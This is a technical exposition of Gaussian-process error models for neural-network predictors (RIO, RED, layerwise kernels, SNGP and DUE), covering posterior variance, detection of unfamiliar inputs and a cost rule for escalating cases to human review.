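The best-known combined design is RIO, short for residual estimation with an input/output kernel. Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, built it for people who already have a trained neural network and want to know how far to trust each output without altering the network. RIO uses a sum of two squared exponential kernels:

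$$k_c\big((x,\hat y),(x',\hat y')\big) = \sigma_{\text{in}}^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell_{\text{in}}^2}\right) + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat y-\hat y')^2}{2\ell_{\text{out}}^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's output for $x$. Adding the kernels means assuming that the systematic error is the sum of two independent functions, one of the input and one of the output.

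To train RIO, the analyst fits a Gaussian process to the network's residuals on its training cases. The analyst chooses the two signal variances, the two length-scales and the noise variance jointly by maximising the marginal likelihood. If one kernel doesn't help explain the residuals, its signal variance can shrink towards zero, so that the model relies almost entirely on the other kernel.

In deployment, the network first computes an output $\hat y$ for a new input. The Gaussian process then takes the input and $\hat y$ and returns a posterior mean $\bar r$ and a posterior variance $v$ for the residual. The corrected prediction is $\hat y + \bar r$, with variance $v$. The published formula for $v$ leaves out the noise variance, which must be included in a prediction interval.

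RIO needs nothing from the predictor except its outputs, so the predictor doesn't have to be a neural network. When Qiu and colleagues applied it to random forests, it significantly reduced the error on 11 of 12 datasets. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) presents RIO as Blight and Ott's 1975 method with a neural network in place of the polynomial. RIO also adds a kernel on the network's output.

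Qiu and colleagues also argue that the combined kernel offers some protection against adversarial inputs, which are altered very slightly to change the output a great deal. The altered input still resembles past inputs, but the output kernel should give high uncertainty. They did not test this, and the argument seems to work only when the new output is itself unusual. If an attacker moves a forecast from six days to nine, and the record has plenty of nine-day forecasts, the input and the output can each resemble past cases, so the sum of the two kernels can miss the change. A product kernel would detect it better because it responds to unfamiliar pairings of input and output.

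### Why fit the residuals and not the targets

Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical argument against discarding the network and fitting a Gaussian process directly to the true values to get uncertainty estimates. They split the true relationship into a part $f$ that suits the Gaussian process and a part $g$ that is too intricate for it. To show that such a $g$ can exist, they give every input a twin extremely close to it, then add a fixed amount to the true value of one and subtract the same amount from the other. A smooth kernel gives the twins nearly equal weights, so the changes cancel, the predictions hardly move, and the Gaussian process treats all of $g$ as noise.

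A neural network is more flexible and may learn part of $g$. Write $r_g$ for whatever the network leaves unlearned, including any spurious complexity that it adds. In the limit where the Gaussian process can't detect $g$ at all, fitting the network's residuals instead of the targets lowers the expected squared error by at least

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(x)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x)^2\right]$$

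If $g$ has a mean square of 9 and the network leaves a residual with a mean square of 1, the gain is at least 8. If the network adds more complexity than it learns, the difference is negative and doesn't guarantee a gain.

The same theorem concludes that correcting the residuals always improves on the network alone, assuming the residuals still contain a part the Gaussian process can learn. RIO, like the method of Mallanna and colleagues, therefore can't help a network that has memorised its training answers. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues stopped training each network once its error on separate validation cases had not improved for ten rounds.

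Fitting residuals also has a practical advantage when the Gaussian process fails. An error model with a prior mean of zero makes no correction where it has no relevant records, so the user is left with the network's prediction. A Gaussian process fitted to the targets falls back on its prior mean, which may be a terrible prediction. In one set of ten runs on the largest dataset, where the target is the release year of a song, a Gaussian process with the combined kernel had an average error of 209 when fitted to the targets and 9.8 when fitted to the residuals. The error when fitted to the targets had a standard deviation of 597 across the runs, so some runs must have failed badly while others did not.

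### Twelve datasets and a set of photographs

Qiu and colleagues tested RIO on 12 public regression datasets with between 308 and 515,345 cases. They ran the experiment 100 times on 11 of them, each time with a new random split into 80% training and 20% test cases, and ten times on the song data with the provider's fixed split. They used the same default settings throughout and measured error as root mean square error, which weights large errors heavily. The table shows five of the datasets, each in its own units.

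| Dataset | Network alone | Gaussian process on the targets | RIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 2.30 | 4.42 | 1.46 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.82 | 3.59 | 3.07 |
| Concrete strength | 6.23 | 6.87 | 5.97 |
| Red wine quality | 0.691 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| White wine quality | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.704 |

RIO had a significantly lower error than the network on all 12 datasets, though the reduction ranged from more than a third on the yacht dataset to between 2% and 3% on the wine datasets. It was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 datasets, and on 8 when judged by predictive density, which measures how much probability a model gave to the values that occurred. In most runs RIO moved more than half of the test predictions closer to the truth, and in some runs on some datasets more than 80%, but it made the rest worse or left them unchanged.

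The most striking result comes from a dataset where the task is to locate a CT scan slice along the body from 384 image features. RIO's error was 0.88, while a Gaussian process fitted directly to the positions had an error of 52. The Gaussian process found no usable similarity between the inputs, so it treated all the variation as noise and predicted values near zero for every slice. Guessing the average position every time would have done better, so the 52 reflects a failed fit more than what a well-tuned Gaussian process could do.

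A Gaussian process fitted to the positions themselves rather than to the network's residuals, but with the network's output as an extra feature, had an error of 0.91. So nearly all of the drop in error from 52 to 0.88 came from the extra feature, and fitting residuals added only a little. The input kernel alone was almost no use for correcting the network here, and mostly left its predictions unchanged. In further runs with a separate length-scale for every feature, the error was 1.12 with the input kernel alone and 0.86 with either the output kernel or the combined kernel.

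The failed fit also shows why interval coverage is a weak test of an error model. The Gaussian process had an error of 52, but its 95% and 90% intervals still had acceptable coverage because they were very wide. Qiu and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by coverage.

They also prove that the combined kernel has a lower expected error than either kernel alone, but the proof assumes that the residual is the sum of an input part and an output part. From this they conclude that adding the output kernel never makes things worse than using the input kernel alone. Their own results include two exceptions, the red and white wine datasets, where adding the output kernel raised the error slightly but significantly, from 0.669 to 0.672 for red wine and from 0.699 to 0.704 for white.

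Qiu and colleagues also applied RIO to a harder problem, using about 172,000 photographs and an existing network that estimates people's ages from them. The "input" kernel used internal features instead of pixels. These came from the output of the network's first stage, reduced by keeping the largest value of each feature across the image. RIO cut the mean absolute error from 7.43 to 6.35 years, whereas a Gaussian process fitted directly to the ages was off by 36 years on average. RIO's 95% intervals contained 94% of the true ages and its 90% intervals contained 91%, but its 68% intervals were somewhat too wide, containing 75%.

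All of these results come from tests on new cases from the same population as the old ones. Random splitting guarantees this, and the song data and the photographs each came from a single collection. In use, an error model may receive cases from a new hospital or a new camera, where the old similarities between cases may not hold.

### Inducing points and computing cost

Exact fitting requires the kernel's value for every pair of records. For 100,000 records, these values form a matrix with ten billion entries, which takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision. Each step of the search for good hyperparameters also repeats a calculation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of records.

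Sparse methods avoid the full matrix by using inducing points, as Mallanna and colleagues did. The model learns a joint Gaussian distribution for the error at these $m$ points and derives every other estimate from it. With $n$ records, computing time grows as $nm^2$ instead of $n^3$, and memory as $nm$ instead of $n^2$. For 100,000 records and 50 inducing points, the largest matrix takes up 40 megabytes instead of 80 gigabytes.

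RIO uses a stochastic variational Gaussian process (SVGP). The exact marginal likelihood is too slow to compute, so SVGP adjusts the positions of the inducing points and the kernel settings together to maximise a lower bound on it. It can also process the records in small batches. Qiu and colleagues fitted RIO with 50 inducing points to the song data's 463,715 training cases in about 33 minutes.

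The earlier example, with residuals of 0.2 at $x=0$ and 1.0 at $x=1$, shows the drawback of this saving. If a single inducing point at $x=0.5$ stands in for both records, with the kernel and noise settings unchanged, every estimate must be a multiple of the kernel centred on that point, so the curve is symmetric around $x=0.5$.

| Input $x$ | Exact posterior mean | With one inducing point |
|---|---|---|
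| 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The estimate in the middle is about right, but the difference between the two ends is lost. A larger model can lose a small region of constant failure in the same way if there is no inducing point nearby. The fitted noise variance then tends to absorb the lost pattern, as it does when the length-scale is too long. Fifty inducing points were enough to lower average error on the 12 datasets, but small regions have little effect on average error. An organisation that uses an error model to find such regions should increase the number of points and check whether the map of errors changes. If it has only a few thousand checked cases, as may be common where people supply the answers, it can fit the model exactly and avoid the problem.

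### Kernels on every layer

A network has many layers, and theory doesn't determine which one groups errors best. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tried using all of them in classifiers, where *confidence* is the probability assigned to the predicted class. Their residual is 1 minus the confidence when the answer is right, and 0 minus the confidence when it is wrong. They took this target from earlier work such as RED, which adapted RIO to classifiers. A network that is 90% confident and wrong has a residual of −0.9.

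For each case, they extracted features from every layer and reduced them by taking the average or the maximum across the layer's channels. The record has one entry per layer for each case, containing that layer's features, the network's confidence and the layer's number. Their main version sums three kernels, one each for the features, the confidence and the layer number. The estimate for a new case uses all the layers together.

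They compared this multi-layer model with Gaussian processes on one layer at a time and with *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides the scores behind the probabilities by a single fitted number. Three of the networks identified military vehicles in radar images, and the fourth classified simulated astronomical objects by how their brightness changed. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping cases by confidence, in percentage points.

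| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | One layer, best to worst | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 (average), 1.4 (maximum) |
| All-convolutional | 18.3 | 16.9 | 8.8 to 14.4 | 8.5 (average), 12.2 (maximum) |
| ResNet-18 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 3.2 (average), 3.0 (maximum) |
| Recurrent (astronomy) | 26.8 | 22.5 | 25.6 to 27.2 | 16.5 |

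The choice of layer matters. On the all-convolutional network, the worst single-layer model's calibration error was more than 50% higher than the best one's. Lee and Kim note that they could identify the best layer only by looking at the test labels. Held-out data would normally show which layer is best, but this network got 98.6% of its validation cases right and only 76.4% of its test cases, so the validation cases contained few of the errors that the error model needs to predict.

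Using every layer removes the need to choose one, but it isn't reliably better. It did best by a wide margin on the astronomy data, but did worse than the best single layer on ResNet-18. With maximum pooling on the standard network, it did worse than no correction. The analyst still has to choose between average and maximum pooling, and that choice changed the result by nearly four points on the all-convolutional network. A second version of the multi-layer model, with the kernels arranged differently, did worse on three of the four networks.

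Calibration error is also the wrong measure for choosing which cases to review. A classifier that is right 76% of the time and reports 76% confidence on every case has a calibration error of zero, but a reviewer can't use that confidence to decide which cases to check. The Brier score, a squared-error measure of the predicted probabilities, rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. With the multi-layer model, it got slightly worse on the all-convolutional network, from 0.406 to 0.409, and improved on the astronomy data, from 0.900 to 0.854. But temperature scaling, which can't use any information about where errors occur, reached 0.851 on the astronomy data. These results are decent evidence that layer features can correct the overall level of confidence, but poor evidence that the features locate mistakes.

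One reason may be that Lee and Kim define the residuals on the training data, where the standard convolutional network got every case right. Without any mistakes, all the residuals are zero or positive, so an error model can learn where the network is underconfident but not where it fails. Cross-validated errors would have given the error model mistakes to learn from.

Repeating cases in the record could also cause trouble. If a case appears five times with the same residual, the standard formulas treat the copies as five observations with independent noise. This makes the posterior variance too small to the extent that the kernel treats the copies as similar. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, a single record lowers the variance at its own location to 0.09, and five identical copies lower it to 0.02 even though they add no evidence. On the astronomy data, where the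 network was right only 30% of the time, the model with all five layers had an average variance of 0.00001. Lee and Kim attribute the poor uncertainty estimates there to the kernel settings, but duplication may also have contributed. Anyone planning to escalate cases by posterior variance should avoid repeating cases or model the shared noise explicitly.

### Language-model embeddings

Language models also produce internal features, usually called *embeddings*, for each token (a word or part of a word) they process. An error model could use the embeddings of an answer as its input features and the probability the language model assigned to the answer as its output feature. This would apply RIO's design to text instead of photographs.

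The approach can work only if embeddings differ between right and wrong answers. *Judge Decoding* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that they do. The paper studies a way to speed up text generation by having a small model draft text and a large one check it. In one experiment, the researchers forced the large model, Llama-405B, to continue from a wrong beginning. It often corrected the mistake, and when it was too late for that, it often added that its answer was wrong. In one example, it wrote that a function for doubling the numbers in a list also changed the original list. The researchers infer that the embeddings of wrong tokens should contain a detectable sign of the error.

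These are selected examples, and the model may have detected the mistake only while processing later tokens, so the embedding of the wrong token itself might reveal little. Their checking method isn't a Gaussian process, so it doesn't show whether errors vary smoothly enough across embeddings for a kernel to be useful. A trained classifier can easily detect a sign of error along one direction in the embeddings even when that sign has almost no effect on the overall distance between two answers. A standard kernel would miss it unless the analyst first reduced the embeddings to the few directions that matter or had enough checked answers to fit a separate length-scale for each embedding dimension.

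## How the posterior variance marks unfamiliar inputs

In the two-point example, with residuals of 0.2 at $x=0$ and 1.0 at $x=1$, the error model estimated an error of only 0.01 at $x=4$, far from both records. The posterior variance exposes estimates of this kind. In the notation used for the posterior mean, it is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The first term is the variance before any errors are recorded. For the squared exponential kernel, it equals the signal variance, here 1, at every input. The second term is the amount by which the records reduce that variance. At $x=0.5$, both kernel values are 0.882 and both weights are 0.517, so the reduction is 2 × 0.882 × 0.517, or 0.91, and the variance is 0.09. At $x=4$, the kernel values are 0.0003 and 0.011, so the reduction is less than 0.001 and the variance stays at 1.00.

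The posterior variance measures unfamiliarity only with a suitable kernel. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the condition that the kernel should depend only on the difference between two inputs, as the squared exponential and Matérn kernels do. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) points out that with a squared exponential kernel, the second term of the variance resembles an estimate of how densely the recorded inputs are packed around $x$. The term has no such interpretation with the kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide neural network of a common type, and that kernel's variance looked less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

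### Where errors were recorded, not how large they were

The recorded residuals don't appear in the variance formula, so if the residual at $x=1$ had been 5.0 instead of 1.0, with the same kernel settings, the posterior variance would be the same.

| Input $x$ | Posterior mean with residual 1.0 | Posterior mean with residual 5.0 | Posterior variance in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
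| 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.69 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 4.36 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.42 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A low variance means the model has good evidence about the error, and that evidence may show that the error is large. Someone who escalated only high-variance cases would act on the predictor's output at $x=1$, where the expected error is 4.36.

Refitting the settings would change the variances, because a residual of 5.0 is very improbable under a signal variance of 1. If the analyst keeps the length-scale fixed and multiplies the signal and noise variances by a common factor, the marginal likelihood is highest at a factor of about 15.6. The posterior variance then rises to 1.4 at $x=0.5$ and 15.6 at $x=4$. It rises by the same factor everywhere, so it still doesn't show where the large error happened.

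With right-or-wrong labels, the posterior variance can also depend on the fitted probabilities, not only on the inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the variance under the Laplace approximation, which weights each record by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fitted probability at that record. A record with a fitted probability of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.99. A region where the predictor is nearly always right therefore needs many more records to reach the same variance than one where it is right about half the time. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a simpler version of the method that omits this weighting, so the variance depends only on the inputs.

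### Uncertainty about the estimate and about the next observation

The next observed residual also contains noise, so its variance is $v(x)+\sigma^2$ rather than $v(x)$. At $x=0.5$, the 95% range is 0.62 ± 0.58 for the systematic error and 0.62 ± 0.85 for the next residual.

The larger variance is the right one for judging whether a newly observed error is surprising. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau, 2026) uses it to detect changes in physical systems such as a pendulum. The method fits a Gaussian process to normal behaviour, scales the deviations in a new run by their expected spread, and raises an alarm if a normal run would rarely deviate so much. In the two-point example, a new residual of 2.0 would be 3.2 standard deviations from the estimate at $x=0.5$ but only 1.9 at $x=4$. This check needs the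 true outcome, which isn't available when someone has to decide whether to escalate a case.

The noise term makes unfamiliar inputs harder to spot. Suppose the noise varies between regions, and a thoroughly recorded region has a posterior variance of 0.05 and a noise variance of 2. Its total variance is 2.05, compared with 1.1 at $x=4$, so a ranking by total variance would put the familiar region first.

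### Reading the mean and the variance together

If the error model estimates a loss, so that errors can't cancel, the mean and variance give a reviewer four situations to tell apart.

| | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low mean** | The predictor was mostly right on similar cases. Acting on its output is reasonable, with occasional spot checks. | The record has little or nothing similar. The low estimate comes mostly from the prior mean and is no evidence that the predictor is accurate. |
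| **High mean** | The predictor was often wrong on similar cases. They need review, and the region may be worth repairing. | The evidence of trouble is thin, perhaps one bad mistake some distance away. A review may catch an error, and will also improve the estimates nearby. |

With the residual of 5.0, $x=1$ has a high mean and a low variance, $x=2$ has a high mean and a fairly high variance, and $x=4$ has a low mean and a high variance. There is no universal threshold for a high variance, but the signal variance is a sensible reference, because a posterior variance close to it means the records have added almost no information about that input. Upper confidence bounds and similar scores combine the mean and variance into one ranking, but then the reviewer can't see which of the two put a case near the top.

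### How uncertainty pulls a probability towards one half

For right-or-wrong labels, the *probit* model uses the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$ to turn the value of the Gaussian process's hidden function into a probability. If the hidden value at an input has posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the probability of a label of 1, averaged over that uncertainty, is

$$P(y=1) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

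To see why, suppose the label is 1 whenever the hidden value plus an independent standard normal draw is positive. That sum has mean $\mu$ and variance $1+v$, and the formula gives the probability that it is positive.

With a posterior mean of 2, the probability of a label of 1 is 0.98 if the variance is 0 and 0.75 if the variance is 8. If a label of 1 means that the predictor was right, the estimated chance of a mistake rises from 2% to 25%. This can change which case a reviewer sees first. A case with a mean of 1 and no variance has a 16% chance of a mistake. It ranks as riskier than the case with a mean of 2 and a variance of 8 if the analyst ignores the variance, but less risky if the analyst averages over the uncertainty.

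The averaged probability still shouldn't replace the variance. A 25% chance of error could come from hundreds of similar cases, a quarter of them wrong, or from almost no evidence. The averaged probability also depends on the prior mean far from the data. A prior mean of zero gives every completely unfamiliar input a 50% chance of error. If the analyst sets the prior mean to match a predictor's overall accuracy of 95%, such an input gets a 5% chance of error, which doesn't show that it is unfamiliar.

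Liu, Padhy and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the pull towards one half. They show that when nothing is known about the answers outside the training domain, the way to minimise the worst possible score under common scoring rules is to use the learned probabilities inside the domain and equal probabilities for all classes outside it. The argument assumes that the answer will be the most damaging one, which they acknowledge is conservative. A pickup truck may be a new class to a network trained on trucks, but the two have a lot in common. For an error model, predicting a 50% chance of error on every unfamiliar input would usually be too pessimistic if the predictor is good, though it may be the safer mistake if a wrong output could do serious harm.

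### RED

RED (residual-based error detection) estimates both numbers for a classifier. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, built it from RIO, the combined-kernel method for predictors with numerical outputs. The Gaussian process learns residuals, each of which is a target score (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the classifier's confidence. Lee and Kim later used the same residuals.

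For a new case, RED adds the posterior mean of the residual to the classifier's confidence, without changing the classifier's answer. The sum is the detection score, and a low score suggests a mistake. The posterior variance measures the uncertainty about the score.

RIO's output kernel compares single numbers, so Qiu and Miikkulainen replaced it with a multi-output kernel that compares the full lists of class probabilities. Two images may both get a 60% probability for "cat", with the other 40% all on "dog" for one and spread over eight classes for the other. The multi-output kernel can distinguish these outputs, which a kernel on the confidence alone would treat as identical.

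They tested RED on 125 small public datasets, with ten runs on each, and compared it with seven other methods of ranking a classifier's answers from most to least suspicious. The mean ranks below are for average precision at finding mistakes, which is high when the answers ranked most suspicious are mostly errors. The last column counts the datasets on which RED was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse. The counts add up to less than 125 because on some datasets the classifier made no mistakes or a method couldn't run.

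| Method | What it is | Mean rank | RED better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Gaussian process on residuals | 1.39 | – |
| Confidence | Highest class probability | 2.93 | 87 / 35 / 0 |
| Entropy | Spread of the class probabilities | 3.47 | 74 / 47 / 1 |
| Trust Score | Agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier | 3.92 | 53 / 44 / 16 |
| Introspection-Net | Second network trained on the first one's outputs | 5.34 | 93 / 29 / 0 |
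| ConfidNet | Second network that predicts the true class's probability | 6.13 | 100 / 22 / 0 |
| DNGO | Bayesian linear regression on the network's outputs | 6.19 | 92 / 17 / 0 |
| SVGP | Gaussian process that predicts right or wrong directly | 6.59 | 98 / 23 / 1 |

The plain Gaussian process came last, so RED's advantage depends heavily on fitting residuals and using the output kernel. The Gaussian process contributes too. When Qiu and Miikkulainen replaced it with Bayesian linear regression and kept the rest of RED the same, the original RED was significantly better on 77 datasets and never significantly worse.

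The margin over other methods is probably exaggerated, though. According to an appendix to the paper's 2020 preprint, the researchers fitted RED from 20 random starting points in each run and reported the average of the best three fits, which they picked using the same performance measures they reported. Someone deploying RED can't pick fits this way because they don't have the true answers, and the plain confidence score didn't benefit from any such selection. The researchers add that training-set statistics, such as the fitted noise variance, seemed effective for choosing a fit, but they didn't use these for the comparison.

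On larger image classifiers, the gains over plain confidence were modest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9% for one network and from 48.8% to 52.5% for another. On a version with 100 kinds, it rose from 71.8% to 73.4%.

Qiu and Miikkulainen then tested whether the variance could identify inputs that didn't belong in the data. They added two kinds of artificial case to each of the 125 test sets, in the same numbers as the real cases. One kind, the *out-of-distribution* cases, consisted of random points with the same average and spread in each feature as the real data. Ranking by RED's variance identified these cases significantly better than ranking by confidence on 101 datasets and worse on 9. It also did better than RED's detection score on 100 and worse on 11. On a more realistic test, telling photographs of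 house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, average precision was 86.3% with the variance and 83.0% with confidence.

The variance did better still on the "adversarial" cases, outperforming confidence on 122 datasets and doing worse on none. According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers made these cases by hand rather than by attacking a network. They copied training inputs that the classifier had got right and assigned each copy a wrong class with a probability of 1.0, which made confidence useless by construction. Each copy exactly matched a training input under the input kernel, so any extra variance had to come from the output, or from the unusual pairing of input and output.

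As with RIO, a sum of two kernels detects such a pairing less well as the record grows. Suppose the record holds two cases that are far apart in both input and output, the signal variance of 1 is split equally between the kernels, and the noise variance is 0.1. An exact repeat of the first case has a posterior variance of 0.09, while the first case's input paired with the second case's output has 0.55. If the record also holds a great many other cases with each of those outputs, the model can estimate the effect of each output precisely, and both variances approach 0.08. RED's good result on the artificial cases is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a real attack on a classifier with a long record.

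In plots for three of the datasets, the variances ran from about 0.08 to 0.11 on one and from 0.21 to 0.25 on another, so an analyst has to set a separate threshold for each error model. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest using the mean and variance together in future work. They also argue that adding RED to a classifier carries almost no risk, because far from the data the detection score falls back to the original confidence. That is reassuring if the original confidence was reasonable, but if the classifier is confidently wrong about a strange input, RED's score will be just as high, and only the variance can give a warning.

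### Strange inputs with familiar features

The posterior variance can fail to flag an unfamiliar input. If a network gives the input nearly the same internal features as cases on record, a kernel on those features computes a high similarity to those cases, and the variance is low. Researchers call this *feature collapse*.

Collapse is a particular danger in deep kernel learning, which trains a network and a Gaussian process on its features together. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace the problem to the complexity term in the training objective, which favours strong correlations between cases. If the inputs are fixed, only a longer length-scale can raise the correlation, but a trainable network can also move the inputs closer together, which doesn't worsen the fit when they have the same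 label. In one illustration, the network squeezed a plane almost into a line and mapped a point from an unrelated area onto one of the classes.

Fitting an error model to a frozen predictor can't collapse the predictor's features further, but any collapse from the predictor's own training remains. The error model's length-scales can cause a similar problem. If recorded errors don't depend on some feature, fitting tends to give that feature a long length-scale. With a length-scale of 100, a new case that lies 10 units beyond every record in that feature alone has a correlation of 0.995 with the nearest record, so its variance is low. The model treats the feature as irrelevant outside the recorded range because it was irrelevant within it.

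*SIKA-GP* (2026) also uses joint training, with a language model that sorts users' requests into 150 known types. It puts a Gaussian process on the language model's features and, after an initial stage, trains the model's last two layers along with the Gaussian process. It then tests whether the Gaussian process's uncertainty can identify requests of no known type.

### Networks that preserve distances

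One remedy is to constrain the network so that it can't map distant inputs close together. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced one such method, spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP), and van Amersfoort and colleagues developed another, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). Both replace the predictor's last layer with a Gaussian process and train the whole network, so they change the predictor itself, unlike an error model added afterwards.

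If $h$ maps inputs to features and $d$ measures distance between inputs, the aim is a *bi-Lipschitz* condition:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x')$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops trivial changes to an input from moving its features far. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which each add a learned change $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If each block's $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha<1$, the bounds for $B$ blocks are $L_1=(1-\alpha)^B$ and $L_2=(1+\alpha)^B$. *Spectral normalisation* limits $\alpha$ by rescaling each layer's weights during training.

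The guarantee is loose, because with ten blocks and $\alpha=0.5$ the network may still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. In practice there may be no guarantee, because researchers allow much larger values to protect accuracy. DUE caps the stretch of each layer's weights at 3, and the software library *probly* (2026) caps it at 6 for SNGP. Liu, Padhy and colleagues say that strictly preserving distances is impossible, and probably undesirable, because networks usually reduce a large input to a shorter list of features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that the steps that shrink an image inside their network don't satisfy the condition.

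SNGP has a further weakness in its Gaussian process layer, which approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random features (1,024 in *probly*). The layer has one weight per feature for each class, and enough data will determine every weight precisely. The variance then approaches zero everywhere, even where there is no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a curve with a gap in the data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was very high in the gap, but with a million it was no higher there than next to the data. DUE uses inducing points, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high.

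To measure the benefit of constraints, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and checked whether they were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers. The score is the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test photograph, so guessing scores 0.5. One deep kernel method scored 0.498 without constraints and 0.959 with them, and another improved from 0.876 to 0.958. All four models classified at least 93% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so the difference barely showed in their accuracy. However, the unconstrained models used a different type of network, so the constraints may not explain the whole gap.

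The better type of ordinary network, without a Gaussian process, scored 0.932 using only the entropy of its class probabilities. SNGP scored 0.940, DUE 0.958, and an ensemble of five networks 0.967 with five times the computation. Reviews disagree on whether SNGP matches ensembles. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) claims that no distance-based method of that time was competitive with them, whereas *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says SNGP matches them at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On this pair of image collections, SNGP scored closer to the ordinary network than to the ensemble.

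DUE's uncertainty was more clearly useful in a test of referral to an expert. The task was to predict how much a treatment would help each individual, using about 750 cases from a programme for infants. When van Amersfoort and colleagues referred a random 10% of cases, DUE's error on the rest was 0.91. When they referred the 10% with the most uncertain predictions, it was 0.48. The same change reduced an ensemble's error from 1.14 to 0.76. On a harder version in which the test cases differed more from the training cases, they referred half of the cases, and choosing them by uncertainty instead of at random reduced DUE's error from 1.63 to 1.05.

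### Unfamiliar cases that the predictor gets right

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, August 2026) shows how poorly unfamiliarity can match error. Its networks predict the airflow over cars as a substitute for slow simulations. They were trained only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested on notchbacks and estate cars as well. One version of the network had Gaussian processes as its output layer. Its uncertainty became more concentrated around the rear of the car, where the shape had changed, and most strongly on the estates.

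The notchbacks were unfamiliar, but the predictions for them were nearly as good as for the fastbacks. The relative error in surface pressure was 0.225 on fastbacks, 0.232 on notchbacks and 0.278 on estates. The error in drag, the figure an engineer is likely to care about, was 0.056 on fastbacks, 0.046 on notchbacks and 0.071 on estates. Sending every notchback for a full simulation would have used a lot of the review budget to correct errors no larger than usual.

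Tangsali and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with an ensemble and with *dropout*, which measures how much a network's answers vary when random parts of it are switched off. On the car data, all three generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger. The ranking of the methods changed with the measure of success and across the three datasets, which covered cars, aircraft wing sections and simulated crashes. In the crash data, the hardest designs to predict weren't necessarily unusual, so measuring distance from the training cases might not identify them. Tangsali and colleagues therefore recommend testing an uncertainty score on both ordinary and deliberately unfamiliar cases before using it to decide which cases to check.

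## Deciding which cases go to a human

To decide which cases to escalate, an organisation needs an error model's estimates, but it also needs to know what a mistake costs, what a review costs and how often its reviewers are wrong.

### The cost rule

Take a predictor whose answers are either right or wrong, and let $p(x)$ be the error model's probability that the answer on input $x$ is wrong. A mistake costs $C$, a review costs $r$, and the reviewer gets a proportion $q$ of cases wrong. Acting on the predictor's answer has an expected cost of $p(x)\,C$, while a review has an expected cost of $r+qC$. Escalating is cheaper when

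$$p(x)\,C > r + q\,C, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p(x) > \frac{r}{C} + q$$

If a mistake costs 100, a review costs 4 and the reviewer errs in 3% of cases, a case should go to the reviewer when the predictor's chance of error is above 7%. A case with a 10% chance of error costs 10 on average without a review and 7 with one. At a 5% chance of error, the average cost is 5 without a review and 7 with one, so the case shouldn't be reviewed, even though the reviewer is more accurate than the predictor.

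The threshold falls as mistakes become more costly. It is 3.4% if a mistake costs 1,000, but it never falls below 3%, because a reviewer who errs in 3% of cases would then add more mistakes than they removed. For numerical predictions, the same rule compares the predictor's expected loss with the cost of review plus the reviewer's expected loss, all in the same units.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a version of this rule to an AI reviewer that checks AI-written financial briefs. Looking up one line of a company's statement takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, knew the true error rate and checked more as it rose, but didn't follow the pattern the theory predicts. The experiment tested one model and isn't direct evidence about people,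 but it suggests that telling a reviewer the error rate and how much time checks and missed errors take may not be enough to get the best amount of checking.

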